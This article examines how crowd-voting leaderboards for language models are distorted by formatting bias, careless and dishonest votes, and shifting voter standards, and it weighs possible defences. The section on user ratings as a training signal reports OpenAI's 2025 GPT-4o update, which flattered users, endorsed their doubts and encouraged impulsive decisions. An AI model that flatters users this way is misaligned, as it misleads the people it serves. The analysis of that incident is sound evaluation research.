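The last column comes from the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. Most of the formatting effects shrink as other features are added to the formula, because long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, and the formula splits the credit among these features. Lists get almost none of it, but that doesn't prove that voters ignore them.

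Bold text has the most robust effect of the formatting features, but the effect is modest, an 11.0% increase in the odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, or about 18 rating points.

Vocabulary variety has a larger effect, worth about 27 points. The researchers measured it as the average share of different words in a 50-word window slid along each answer. This measure barely depends on length, unlike a count over the whole answer. Voters have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so the finding suggests that they do more than glance at the layout. Varied wording may also be a sign of specific, informative content. Leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, reduced the effect only to 13.3%.

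Layout seems to matter less in longer conversations. With all features included, bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when visitors voted after one prompt, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary hardly changed. By the later turns, visitors have seen how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions, so they may rely less on appearance. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may be more careful readers to begin with.

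Together, these small effects change the ranking substantially. With every feature included, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the company's more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

### Whether the adjusted ranking is better

Judging an adjusted ranking by whether it looks sensible only compares it with a prior opinion. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st, while Mistral Medium 2508, made by the French company Mistral, dropped from 2nd to 28th. Someone who already believed that GPT-5.3 was the better model would take this as a sign that the correction works.

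Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven measures of ability that don't depend on arena votes, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and covered 38 of the models. The raw ranking's correlation with the index was 0.717. Correcting for formatting lowered it to 0.703, and also correcting for length and language lowered it to 0.635.

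Style control reduced the ranking's match with all seven measures. None of the reductions was statistically clear, and the measures overlap in the models and skills they cover, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. The comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, whose ranks had changed most noticeably. It can't show that style control makes the ranking worse, but it doesn't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is closer to the models' true ability.

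Good presentation may partly be a sign of a good answer. If someone asks how two pension plans differ, a table may be more useful than three paragraphs, and a capable model will use one. In the French data, the models that people preferred also tended to format more, with a correlation of 0.60. Style control doesn't distinguish helpful tables from decorative ones, so it discounts both. It also discounts length, even when an answer is longer because it covers an important exception.

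Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Readers can trust a model's rank more if it is similar in both. If the rank moves by 40 places, it depends mainly on what voters should reward, which is unsettled.

An experiment could settle part of that question. In each battle, the platform would randomly choose one of the two answers and display it without bold text, headers or lists. If formatting made no difference, the plain answers would win half of the decisive votes. Detecting an effect as small as the 11.0% for bold text would take about 2,900 decisive votes, a number compar:IA has collected in about two weeks on average. The result would show how much formatting itself sways voters, but not whether it should, since plain text can be harder to use. In 2024 LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas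 and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

### When user ratings became a training signal

When ratings reward the wrong things, a leaderboard based on them misleads its readers, and a model trained on them can acquire bad habits. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

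OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favour agreeable answers. According to the company, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

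OpenAI's automatic evaluations before the release looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it decided to trust the users' reaction and release the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users enjoy flattery, a model that flatters them will do well on all three. Exposing the problem would have required a different kind of check, such as the testers' judgment or a test in which agreeing with the user is the wrong answer.

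Thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause of the change. The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the company, says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. An arena vote is also short-term feedback, because the visitor casts it moments after reading, before acting on the advice or running the code.

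Different crowds also reward different behaviour. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared arena votes with two other collections of human preferences. Unlike the other groups, the arena voters didn't favour polite answers, and they barely favoured answers that were less harmful or raised ethical considerations. A developer who wants those qualities has to get them from another source.

### What one click can show about accuracy

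*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated how much accuracy affected votes in 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. A language model scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers then estimated how those scores, the style of the answers and the voters' tastes combined to produce the votes. Language models have biases as judges, and a second model often disagreed with the first about middling scores, though it put 81% of answers in the same broad band.

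Accuracy mattered more than anything else measured, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. Given two answers alike in style and from the same model, a typical voter would prefer one scored 7 for accuracy to one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect 10 to a 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, so the extra length could more than make up for the drop from 10 to 7.

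The Arena battles give less support to Surge AI's claim that confidence beats accuracy. Assertive answers did very slightly worse than others of the same accuracy, although *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had suggested that people are more likely to believe a statement if it sounds assertive. The Arena result is an average over true and false answers, so a confident tone might still help a false one.

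Voters also differ widely. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% give accuracy no weight, although this figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. About 46% dislike emoji, even though the average voter slightly likes them. Style control subtracts the same average effect for every voter, so it can't show what a particular voter wanted.

The weak effect near the top of the scale matters more as models improve. In these battles, 56% of answers already scored 9 or 10. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke argues that people struggle to judge answers once models know about as much as they do. He asked Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, received two detailed answers with different emphases, and couldn't tell which was better. He thinks people judge better when they use a model for real work, because they can easily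 tell, for example, whether code runs.

We can use these estimates to calculate how likely a vote is to be right. Suppose one answer deserves a 10 and the other a 3, and nobody knows which is which. If the answers are otherwise alike, a typical voter picks the better one about 79% of the time. When one answer leads by three votes, the probability that it is the better one rises to about 98%. When the scores are 10 and 7, a single vote is right only 57% of the time, and it takes a lead of 11 votes to reach 95%. These figures assume that voters make their mistakes independently, and more votes won't help if voters all share the same misconception.

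Arena collects only one vote on each pair of answers. The platform could show the same pair to other visitors, but, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. A stranger can still check questions of fact, such as the size of a cake pan. Checking a random sample of 400 decisive votes would show how often the less accurate answer had won, to within about five percentage points. The Berkeley students needed three to five minutes per battle, so one person could check the sample in 20 to 33 hours.

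## Limiting careless and dishonest votes

Some people try to judge the answers but miss factual errors. Others don't try, and some may want a particular model to win regardless of what it wrote. A platform can try to keep these careless and dishonest votes out, or ask voters for more than one click. Most of these measures burden honest voters, and some discard honest votes along with the bad ones.

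### Three kinds of poor vote

Zhao and colleagues distinguish apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary votes. Apathetic voters don't care about the result and click more or less at random, perhaps to see the models' names. Adversarial voters want to raise or lower a particular model. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best with a question that has no single right answer, such as "How can the education system be improved?"

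Sincere, careless and dishonest votes can leave the same record. Suppose someone asks how to improve schools and prefers an answer recommending smaller classes to one recommending better teacher training. The voter may believe in smaller classes, may have clicked without reading, or may work for the company whose model wrote the answer. Asking a second person doesn't show which of these is true, because honest people also disagree about such questions.

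To find out how much they disagree, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on language research. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They judged answers from four models to open-ended questions on five qualities: thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

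$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P is how often two annotators agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Across 20 combinations of quality and model pair, kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and was below zero in five.

The students were careful and had clear instructions, so disagreement alone is poor evidence of carelessness. However, the study was small, and the students hadn't asked the questions themselves. Zhao and colleagues also argue that arbitrary votes are worth keeping. If people split evenly over two models' answers, the models are probably about equally good at that kind of question.

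### What random votes do to ratings

Suppose a share r of all votes are coin flips. A model that would win a share p of honest votes then wins

$$p' = (1 - r)\,p + \frac{r}{2}$$

If a tenth of votes are coin flips, a 64% win rate falls to 62.6% (0.9 × 64% + 5%), and a 100-point Elo lead shrinks to about 90 points. A 400-point lead shrinks to about 327. A win rate above 50% stays above 50% on average, so evenly spread noise narrows the gaps between models but doesn't reverse them. It has the same effect on the differences between scores in a reward model trained on the votes.

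The noise also raises the number of votes needed to settle a close contest by about 23%. It shrinks a small lead by a tenth, and the number of votes needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size.

This seems hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which randomising 10% of some 55,000 Arena votes moved Llama 2 13B up from 39th to 34th and Mistral 7B down from 36th to 41st, while Llama 2 7B stayed 21st. But when the researchers randomised only 5% of the votes, Llama 2 13B fell two places. Because it fell with less noise and rose with more, it was probably changing places with models nearly equal to it.

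The number of votes supports this reading. The data covered 64 models with an average of about 1,800 votes each, so a model's rating had a margin of error of at least 16 points either way. Replacing a tenth of 1,800 evenly split votes with coin flips typically moves a model's rating by only about 4 points. If that was enough to move models five places, the ratings in the middle of the table must have been so close that the original votes couldn't establish the order either.

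Zhao and colleagues chose 10% as an illustration because nobody had measured how many Arena votes are random. The arithmetic also assumes that careless voters favour no model, which isn't true of those who skim and choose the longer answer.

### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings to confirm the change. Removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

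Both votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview, the version that had been second, lost to Vicuna 13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous 7B (ranked 45th). Upsets affect ratings more than expected results do because the Bradley–Terry formula responds to the difference between the result and its prediction. If it gives the stronger model a 90% chance of winning, a win differs from the prediction by 0.1 and a loss by 0.9, so a loss pulls the model's rating down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up.

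A ranking can be this fragile simply because the leaders are close, so the result doesn't show that two careless voters chose the winner. The search picked out two votes from about 1.65 billion possible pairs, and the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost level. Huang and colleagues also applied their method to nearly 110,000 NBA games, where there are no careless voters, and removing 17 games changed the top team.

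MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, was much more robust. Changing which model ranked first required removing 92 of 3,355 expert judgments, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the experts and the carefully designed questions. The experts may matter less than the questions, because the figure was still 1.7% when a language model judged the answers. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between its top models may simply be larger.

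*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also considers adding and reversing votes. On the same Arena data, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough to change the top model. Huang and colleagues had needed to remove only two. Both search methods are approximate, so neither establishes the minimum number of votes needed.

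Margins of error offer some protection. Across seven datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes to put a model above its neighbour with no overlap between their margins as they needed just to swap the two. Random changes barely affected the order, but the researchers made at most 30, whereas Zhao and colleagues randomised roughly 5,700 votes.

### How many dishonest votes it takes

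Dishonest votes do more damage than random ones because they all shift the result in the same direction. A model that wins half its honest votes still wins half overall if a tenth of its votes are random. If that tenth always goes to the model instead, its win rate rises to 55% and it gains about 35 Elo points.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), whose authors include Arena's three founders, simulated attacks on a log of 1.7 million votes to estimate how many dishonest votes it takes to change a model's rank. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 dishonest votes, and six of the eight possible moves took fewer than 1,000. Raising the fifth model to first took 3,127. Raising a model in 129th place by four places took only 381, because it had far fewer genuine votes to outweigh.

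Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful attempt would look like ordinary voting. New models are more vulnerable to manipulation than established ones because they start with few votes and platforms often show them more frequently.

### What the defences cost honest voters

**Bot checks.** Checks that run in the background require almost no effort from visitors, but they don't stop every bot. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated queries past Arena's checks and were able to vote. They voted only "tie" to avoid distorting the data. A puzzle before every vote would make automated voting more expensive, but people who gain nothing by voting may not bother to solve it.

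**Vote limits.** According to Zhao and colleagues, Arena limited daily votes from each network address in 2024. It now tells visitors they can vote as often as they like. A strict limit would discard many votes. In the 2023–24 log, a lifetime limit of 20 votes per voter identifier would have removed about 16% of all votes on unchanged models, counting only the losses from the most active 1% of identifiers. Students voting through one university address would also have to share one allowance.

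Limiting prompts hinders manipulation more than limiting votes does. In the simulation, raising the fifth-ranked model to first took about 206,000 prompts, because most of the pairs shown didn't include it. The attacker would need 157 accounts if each could cast 20 votes, but 2,060 if each could send only 100 prompts. However, people come to Arena to use models for free, and an enthusiast could reach the 100-prompt limit in a few days.

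**Logins.** Requiring an account tied to an email address or phone number makes each extra identity harder to create, and most honest visitors already have both. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* notes that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous. Someone may avoid asking about a debt or an illness, which would make the prompts less representative. A platform could keep voting open to everyone and also calculate the ranking from logged-in votes alone. If a model did much better among anonymous voters, its votes should be investigated.

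**Anomaly tests** compare a person's votes with how others voted on the same pairs of models. In 2024 LMSYS tried its version on 25 voters with clearly abnormal behaviour and 25 ordinary ones. At the more cautious of two settings, it caught 13 of the abnormal voters and wrongly flagged one ordinary voter.

Even that error rate could be too high if misconduct is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 voters are abnormal. At the rates in the LMSYS trial, the test would catch 104 of them and wrongly flag 392 of the 9,800 honest voters. The error rate is a very rough estimate, based on one mistake among 25 people, but most of the flagged voters would still be honest unless the true rate is much lower. The test also needs many votes from each person. The ordinary voters in the trial had each cast at least 50, whereas the identifiers in Arena's log averaged fewer than four.

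A dishonest voter can also avoid detection by following the public leaderboard when voting on models whose ratings they aren't trying to change. One countermeasure is to publish slightly altered ratings, so that anyone who follows them stands out. Larger alterations catch more people but make the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, explains which models it lists and how it pairs them, but describes no checks on voters. Arena may have good reason to keep the details secret, but it could still publish the share of votes it discards and a ranking that includes them. This would show how much its checks change the ranking without revealing how to evade them.

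### Why filtering by agreement removes honest minorities

The simplest way to look for bad voters is to find those who disagree with everyone else. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger with an example in which two groups of voters compare six models, A to F. Everyone in the first group, which makes up 60% of voters, ranks the models from A (best) to F (worst). Everyone in the second group ranks them in the opposite order. Voters therefore split 60 to 40 on every pair of models, and the Bradley–Terry ranking runs from A to F.

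In this example, a few people who click at random join a crowd that otherwise votes consistently. The table shows how often each kind of voter agrees with the rest of the crowd and how often they repeat their choice when they see the same pair again.

| Voter | Agrees with others | Repeats own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 100% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 50% |
| Minority | 40% | 100% |

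A filter that removed the people who agreed least with others would remove the honest minority before the random clickers. The remaining votes would be nearly unanimous, so the ranking would look more certain even though it left out 40% of the voters.

Showing voters some pairs twice and checking whether they make the same choice avoids this. Suppose an honest voter does so 94% of the time, and the platform repeats five pairs and allows one contradiction. The honest voter passes about 97% of the time and a random clicker 19%. However, repeated pairs add little new information. Five would use up a third of the roughly 15 votes that returning voters cast on average in Arena's log, and most visitors never cast five votes. Adversarial voters would also pass, since they know which model they want to win.

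*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. When a second expert in a similar field judged 400 of these comparisons, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. When the original experts judged comparisons again after at least two weeks, they repeated their own choices 94% of the time. If carelessness explained all the disagreement, experts would have contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted each other. Some may have remembered their earlier choices, but much of the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences in judgment.

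Even without a filter, one ranking can serve a minority badly. In the example, the top three models are the three that the 40% like least. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population in which voters also split 60 to 40 on every pair of models, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C, so the same top three suits that population well. Both populations produce the same totals for each pair, so no formula that uses only those totals can tell them apart.

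Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A top-k list meets it if, for each model left off the list, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For a top three the limit is a third. In the example, 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, so the list fails.

The researchers then used rankings from 20 prompt categories in LMArena's data to simulate voters whose tastes varied by subject. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed the standard for the top four and top five when tastes within each category were very similar, and passed in every case when they were very diverse. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found that groups in LMArena's data differed substantially in which models they preferred.

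The two ranking methods that Haghtalab and colleagues devised passed in every simulation. But the platform has to choose each person's pairs based on their earlier votes, and the number of comparisons each person must make grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Arena's typical visitor doesn't vote that often. Operators also can't apply the methods to old vote records. A more practical step is to publish separate rankings for large groups of voters or prompts, which at least shows readers where tastes differ.

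### Asking for more than a click

Zhao and colleagues recommend asking voters for written reasons, which could make apathetic visitors think harder or decide not to vote. Reasons can also help distinguish votes based on taste from careless ones. For example, "I wanted a shorter answer" explains a choice that might otherwise look like a mistake. But writing takes longer than clicking, and a careless voter can have a chatbot write the reason. SciArena makes reasons optional, which protects turnout but lets careless voters skip them. An operator could require a reason for a random 5% of votes and measure how many people leave when asked.

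Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, so that the rating formula can give less weight to low-confidence votes. This adds only one click and helps with honest voters who know they are guessing, but someone who wants a particular model to win will always choose "very confident".

Platforms can also replace the single verdict with several narrower questions. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project by Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. Each participant chooses a topic, sends the same messages to two unnamed models at once, and then answers five questions about which was better.

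Ties made up 10% of answers about the overall winner, compared with 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. Collecting the same number of decisive answers about trust would therefore take about 2.6 times as many comparisons. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test a model's ethics. If so, asking more people won't help much, and the platform needs prompts that raise ethical issues.

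Other questions were more informative. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for performing tasks and reasoning but eighth for communication style, a difference that a single vote would not show. But narrower questions don't guarantee agreement. The four students in the earlier test also judged separate qualities, and their agreement was still close to chance.

### Experts: more careful votes, but fewer of them

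SciArena recruited 102 researchers for its first round. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers, used AI tools for reading scientific literature, and completed an hour of training. The site reports 20,832 votes, of which 89% were decisive, compared with about 64% in Arena's 2023–24 log. The models and questions differed, so expertise may not explain all of that gap.

Researchers also seem to read citations more critically than the general public. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. In SciArena, answers with supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.155), while answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones tended to lose (−0.154). The comparison is imperfect because the SciArena team grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, removed most formatting, and gave both models the same retrieved papers.

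SciArena later opened to the public, and three members of its team reviewed a sample of the new votes. Of the 133 votes whose subject they understood well enough to judge, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. The 9% error rate is far below the 52% that Surge AI reported for Arena, and the SciArena team explains how it arrived at its figure. However, only one person reviewed each vote, and the reviewers were judging their own platform.

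The difficulty is getting enough votes. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked second on SciArena after 341 battles, four points ahead of GPT-5, which had 357. Each score had a margin of error of at least 36 points, so this many votes, however careful, couldn't show which model was better.

Careful voters can make up for small numbers only to a limited extent. For comparing two close models, 100 attentive votes are worth about 156 votes from a crowd if a fifth of the crowd's votes are random, and 400 if half are. A public site can often collect the extra votes more cheaply than it can recruit specialists. Experts are worth their cost mainly where the crowd shares a mistake, such as trusting a citation that doesn't support the claim.

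### Representative panels

An open website also has the weakness that it collects votes only from people who choose to visit it, which a recruited panel can address. HUMAINE recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and divided them into 22 groups by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. It then weighted the results to match census data. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, its preferences count twice as much.

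Age made the largest difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Small samples also make ranks vary, but the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected the ranks in ethnic and political groups about as much as those in age groups.

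Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the project measures. It can't turn people who sign up for paid studies into a random sample of their age group, and HUMAINE didn't stratify by education or income. Paying participants also brings back the problem of careless clicking. HUMAINE required at least three messages per conversation, used a language model to warn people who made little effort, and removed them after three warnings. This affected fewer than 1.6% of participants. But the check covered only the messages, so someone could hold a sensible conversation and then answer all five questions at random.

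Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes, or £2.25 per comparison. The project's 119,890 judgments, at five per comparison, come to about 24,000 comparisons and £54,000 in pay. Rating one new model to within 5 points would take about 20,600 comparisons, allowing for ties, and cost about £46,000, which few platforms could afford for every release.

A panel costs much less if it only checks a ranking that volunteers have already produced. The top five models form ten pairs. Showing each pair to 400 people from groups that rarely visit the site would cost about £9,000 and measure each win rate to within roughly five percentage points. That is not precise enough to rank models that are nearly tied, but it would show whether a clear favourite among the site's visitors is also the favourite of these groups.

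## When old votes stop being comparable

An honest, careful vote can still mislead someone who uses it two years later. By then voters may expect more of a model, so "both are bad" may no longer mean what it did. The original voter was also judging older models' answers, which may be unlike anything a newer model writes. Rising standards mainly distort measures of satisfaction, and outdated answers mainly cause problems in training.

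### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

When users complain that a chatbot has got worse, its developer may have changed it, or the users may have come to expect more. To tell which, researchers need models that stay the same while people keep judging them without knowing their names. Chen and colleagues found 106 such frozen models in Arena's public log. Some are dated versions that developers offer as unchanging, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, and others have published weights. Visitors cast 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024.

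The researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times:

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

Each pair has its own α, so the trend can't come from Arena showing weaker pairs more often. The "both are bad" share averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (β), or 1.91 points a month in 2024 alone. Between mid-2023 and 2024, the share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

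The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, while ties held steady. Voters who did pick an answer still chose the stronger model's about two thirds of the time, and that share showed no trend from January to August 2024, give or take 2 points over the whole period. In 2023 the share fell in the first months, when Arena had few votes on a small set of early models, and from December it stayed four to six points below its starting level. The evidence that comparisons hold steady is therefore strong only for 2024.

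Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold. Voters reject both answers when even the better one falls short of a standard they have in mind, but they don't need that standard to choose between the two.

A rising standard can still affect ratings through the way a platform scores ties. Chen and colleagues, for example, counted both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model in their own ratings. Under this rule, if the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and these make up 64% of all votes, it leads by 75 points. If decisive votes then fall to 57% because people reject more answers, the lead shrinks to 67 points, even though the stronger model still wins two thirds of them. Calculating ratings from decisive votes alone avoids this.

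### Returning voters and newcomers

The crowd could have become harsher without any individual changing, if enthusiasts had left and sceptics had arrived. To check, Chen and colleagues tracked voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Within individual identifiers, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.90 points a month. In the 11,642 votes cast under the same identifier on the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30.

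Newcomers also became harsher. Looking only at each identifier's first recorded vote, the researchers found a rise of 1.25 points for each month later a voter arrived. Using other chatbots before coming to the site had presumably raised people's standards.

Both findings are weaker because identifiers track network addresses rather than people. Some apparent newcomers may be regulars voting from a new address. Experienced voters are harsher, so a growing number of these miscounted regulars could produce part of the newcomers' trend.

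Meeting one strong model didn't make voters harsher in their next battle, so Chen and colleagues favour adaptation-level theory, a psychological theory that people judge things against a reference built up over long experience. It would also explain why satisfaction across the site hardly changed as models improved. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a model drawn from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023.

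An average can also stay steady while people change their minds in opposite directions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes models trained on one person's answers from a single session and tested on that person's later sessions. In one set of results, the models made more errors the more questions the person had answered since training. Such changes may have little effect on a ranking based on thousands of voters, but a system tailored to one user needs fresh answers.

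### Testing prompts, serving and the website

Other things can change even when the two models stay the same. People may have asked harder questions, developers may have run the same models differently, and Arena changed its website. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis in ways that should have removed the trend if one of these changes had caused it.

| Possible cause | Test | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
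|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjusting for language, content, difficulty and conversation | 1.57 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Different serving | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Different serving | Only eight models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Website changes | Only trends between 11 major changes | 2.61 |
| Website changes | Only trends between all 56 changes | 1.03 |

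The log contains no prompt text, so the adjustment for prompts relies on tags that a language model assigned. Prompts may have become more demanding in ways the tags miss, but the measured features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. If unmeasured features were related to the trend as strongly as the measured ones, prompts would have to explain about 23% of that variation to account for the whole trend.

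The serving tests are less conclusive. A developer can run an unchanged model with new hidden instructions or a shorter limit on its answers. Of the 40 models the researchers checked, only eight kept a steady answer length. The trend was weaker among those eight, so changes in serving may account for part of the 1.71 points. The quality of those eight models' answers could still have changed even though their length didn't.

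On average, jumps in the "both are bad" share were no larger at major changes to the website than at arbitrary dates. But the share jumped by almost nine points in the log's last week, when daily traffic rose from about 5,800 battles to 7,500. Leaving that week out lowers the overall trend to 1.56 points a month. The share rose in all 28 versions of the analysis, by 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, so the trend's direction is much more certain than its size.

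The data end in August 2024, and models have improved a lot since then, so we can't tell from this log whether voters' standards kept rising at the same pace. We also can't tell whether voters demand more or have learned to spot flaws. If they mainly got better at spotting flaws, the later votes are more accurate as well as harsher.

### Correcting for the drift

If voters become harsher towards all models alike, researchers can estimate the effect on one model from votes on the others. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Seventeen appeared to be getting worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers estimated the drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from the model's own figures, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Three models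 still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works well on average but not for every model.

Suppose a model's "both are bad" share rises from 17% to 24% in four months against the same opponents, while the share for fixed reference pairs rises by 6.8 points, as expected from a drift of 1.71 points a month. That leaves 0.2 points of the 7-point rise to attribute to the model. With 2,000 votes on the model and 10,000 on the reference pairs at each date, the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way, so there is no sign that the model has changed. If the reference pairs had risen by only 2 points, the remaining 5 would be good reason to check whether an update had damaged the model.

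The reference models should resemble the model under review. Pairs of models with published weights drifted by 2.12 points a month, and pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions by 1.41. Over four months the difference adds up to 2.8 points, enough to hide a real decline or suggest one that never happened.

Frozen models still receive new prompts, so Chen and colleagues suggest using saved answers to fixed prompts as a stricter reference. They also recommend asking voters separately which answer is better and whether it is acceptable. A platform should still publish the uncorrected share, because users' needs may really have grown and developers need to know whether today's users are satisfied.

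### Answers that a newer model no longer writes

Correcting for harsher voters doesn't make old votes suitable for training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as preference pairs whose answers come from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Pairs with answers from other models are off-policy, so almost everything in an arena's archive is off-policy for a new model.

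DPO learns only from the recorded pairs, so if the new model would almost never write either answer in a pair, training on that pair may barely affect what it does write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a related problem with reward models. As training continues, the model's answers stop resembling those that people judged, so the reward model's scores become less accurate. Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the model's current answers. The correction needs no new labels and improved the final model, but it can do little if the archive contains no answers like the current ones.

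Even a model's own answers can become outdated within one training run. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on prompts from real ChatGPT users. The model wrote all its answers before training in one version and wrote new ones during training in others. An existing reward model chose the best and worst answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with reference answers, the original model won 27.3% of comparisons. Training on the fixed answers raised this to 53.2%, and training on new answers at every step raised it to 83.1%. Updating the model that wrote the answers only every ten steps gave 81.6%, so training data can be slightly out of date without much loss.

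Fresh answers don't always help a model more than existing ones, though. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own answers with training on those in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using the same automatic judge to label both. Llama 3 gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own answers and 3.1 from the existing ones. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 from its own answers and 12.7 from the existing ones. But once Zephyr had trained on the existing answers, another round on them added only 3.0 points, while a round on its own answers added 12.5.

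Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later needs good examples close to its own writing. An archive can supply the first round, especially for a weak model, but it is less useful once the model writes better answers than the archive contains. Answers from another model of similar ability can also be a poor substitute for the model's own. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B improved by at most 1.7 points when it trained on answers from aya-3B, much less than when it trained on its own.

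These experiments relied on automatic labels, but Meta found a similar problem with human ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly updated the models behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared replies in successive batches. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the annotators' September choices in saved conversations, but only 57.2% of their October choices. For live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing.

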